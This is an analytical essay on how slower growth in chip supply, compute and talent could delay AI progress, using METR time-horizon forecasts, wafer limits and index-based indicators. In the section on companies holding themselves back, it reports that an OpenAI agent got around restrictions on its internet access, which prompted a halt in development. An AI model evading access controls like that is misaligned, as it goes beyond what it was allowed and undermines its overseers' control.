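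Growth in chip supply may slow first. AI computing capacity has grown so quickly partly because AI chips took advanced wafers that would have gone into phones and computers. High-performance computing, mostly AI, already brings in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue, so taking all the rest would increase its share by only about half. After that, growth can come only from making more advanced wafers and getting more calculation from each one. If advanced wafer capacity grows by 25 per cent a year and calculation per wafer by 30 per cent (using calculation per dollar as a rough substitute), AI computing capacity would grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year (1.25 × 1.3). If every generation improved on the last by as much as Nvidia claims for Rubin, the factor would be about 2.3. Growth slows in Davidson's model for the same reason.

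Power could also become the tighter limit, as Epoch AI expected in 2024. Larger projects take longer to plan and build, so companies have to commit money further ahead.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute alone. In the long run this gives

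growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

Here r is the return to research, and s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises with 1 per cent more training compute, estimated at about 0.45. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which suggests that s stayed constant. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve that of the time horizon, after an adjustment that takes months.

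Under this rule, if compute growth fell from 3.3 times a year to 1.5 times, each doubling of task length would take about three times as long (ln 3.3 ÷ ln 1.5 = 2.9). A doubling time of four months would become about a year.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, reported by The Information, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then not complete month-long tasks half the time until 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows.

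To test whether s is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so if s is constant, the horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, but the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other test scores, and the line flattened for the largest models. When they allowed for this flattening, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

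### How strong is the case for a delay?

The most questionable assumption is that research needs only compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a self-sustaining software acceleration from the start. They also tried a version that includes human researchers, whose number keeps growing while compute growth slows. In that version, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small partly because staff had been growing by a factor of only about 1.6 a year, much more slowly than compute, and partly because slower compute growth reduces the size of final training runs as well as the number of experiments.

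If efficiency depended on researchers alone and kept improving at its old pace, the same cut would lower the growth of the time horizon by only about 26 per cent. A chip shortage delays AI in both cases, but about half as much if algorithmic progress depends on talent alone. The second and third rows of the opening table reflect the same difference.

Evidence from 2026 somewhat supports the view that software progress can speed up without a matching increase in compute. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed relationship between software progress and compute. But this evidence covers one company over about a year, and the company's spending on experiments was also growing quickly.

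The time horizon has grown faster since 2024, possibly because AI has begun to speed up research. Kokotajlo suggested another explanation in December 2025: companies had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving a score. They could increase it quickly because it initially used little of their training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses most of that compute, it can grow no faster than the total, and progress should slow. At the time, he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but the fast trend was continuing when he updated his forecast in 2026.

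OpenAI's projection is a weaker basis for a forecast than the formula, because it dates from September 2025 and companies revise such plans when revenue or chip supply changes. The limits on wafers do not depend on anyone's projection, so compute growth seems likely to slow towards the end of the decade even if OpenAI finds more money. The length of the resulting delay is much less certain, because it depends on how much research AI can do by then with the chips it has.

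### When AI companies hold themselves back

These forecasts all concern how fast companies can develop AI, but in 2026 some companies chose to go more slowly. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI halted further work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI slowed down because it wasn't confident enough that it could control its models, not because it lacked customers, money, researchers or chips.

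The AI Futures Project did not previously say whether its forecast dates allowed for decisions to pause development. It now says the dates apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects further pauses would need to add time to the forecasts.

A pause of a few weeks delays AI development little. OpenAI's researchers moved other work onto most of the processors freed by its August restrictions, and its competitors kept working. Even a year-long halt to research and training across the industry might delay AI by less than a year, because companies would keep adding chips. At the rates in the opening table, they would end the halt with 3.3 times as much compute and would have missed only the threefold gain in efficiency. Once they had trained new models with the added compute, they would be about six months behind.

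This assumes they don't cancel their chip orders. Training and research made up about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, so a long halt would remove a large part of its demand unless customers used the freed chips. A company also earns nothing from models it withholds, so it has less money for its next order.

Even the possibility of a long pause could reduce chip supply. In the earlier invented example, demand in 2029 was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200 units, and the foundry built 133 because it wanted at least a 67 per cent chance of using each one. Now suppose the foundry also sees a one-in-four chance that AI companies slow down and demand stays at 100. With the same threshold, it builds 111 units, or 17 per cent fewer. Even if the slowdown never comes, AI companies will have 22 fewer units available in 2029.

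Governments could impose a much longer delay. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This delay is several times the two years the group attributed to slower input growth and experimental compute.

### What we should see by 2028

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a way to check these possibilities. Cunningham and colleagues use a gain of 6.5 points on the index for each e-fold increase in effective compute. At that rate, effective compute growing 9.9 times a year should add 6.5 × ln 9.9 = 15 points a year. That matches the current rate in the AI Futures Project's model, though part of the agreement may be luck. The table applies the same conversion to slower growth.

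| | Compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Index points per year | Chip rental prices | Ordinary research engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by chips | 1.5 | 1.5–3 | 5–10 | high, even for older chips | wait for processors |
| Limited by talent | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10 | falling, with processors idle | scarce, with rising pay |
| No tight limit | 3.3 or more | 3 or more | 15 or more | falling, with processors in use | AI does much of their work |

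The index alone can't distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of talent, because either could produce about 10 points a year. Prices are better evidence. If chips were the limit, companies would still pay high prices for processors several years old, and chipmakers would be sold out far ahead. If talent were the limit, those processors would get cheaper and some would sit unused, while companies competed for engineers well outside the small group of famous researchers. A talent shortage would also mean that AI had not taken over much of the research.

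Programmers' productivity provides another test. In the AI Futures Project's simplest forecast, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as productive, that the part of that multiplier above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. Reaching 20 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to 2028. If programmers are then 20 times as productive but the index is rising by only five points a year, experimental compute is most likely what limits AI research, unless AI has also failed to get better at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments, but only on tasks with answers that are easy to check.

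A long safety pause would make these signs harder to interpret. The index would rise slowly and chips would get cheaper, as they would if talent were the limit, but AI companies would have little reason to bid up engineers' pay.
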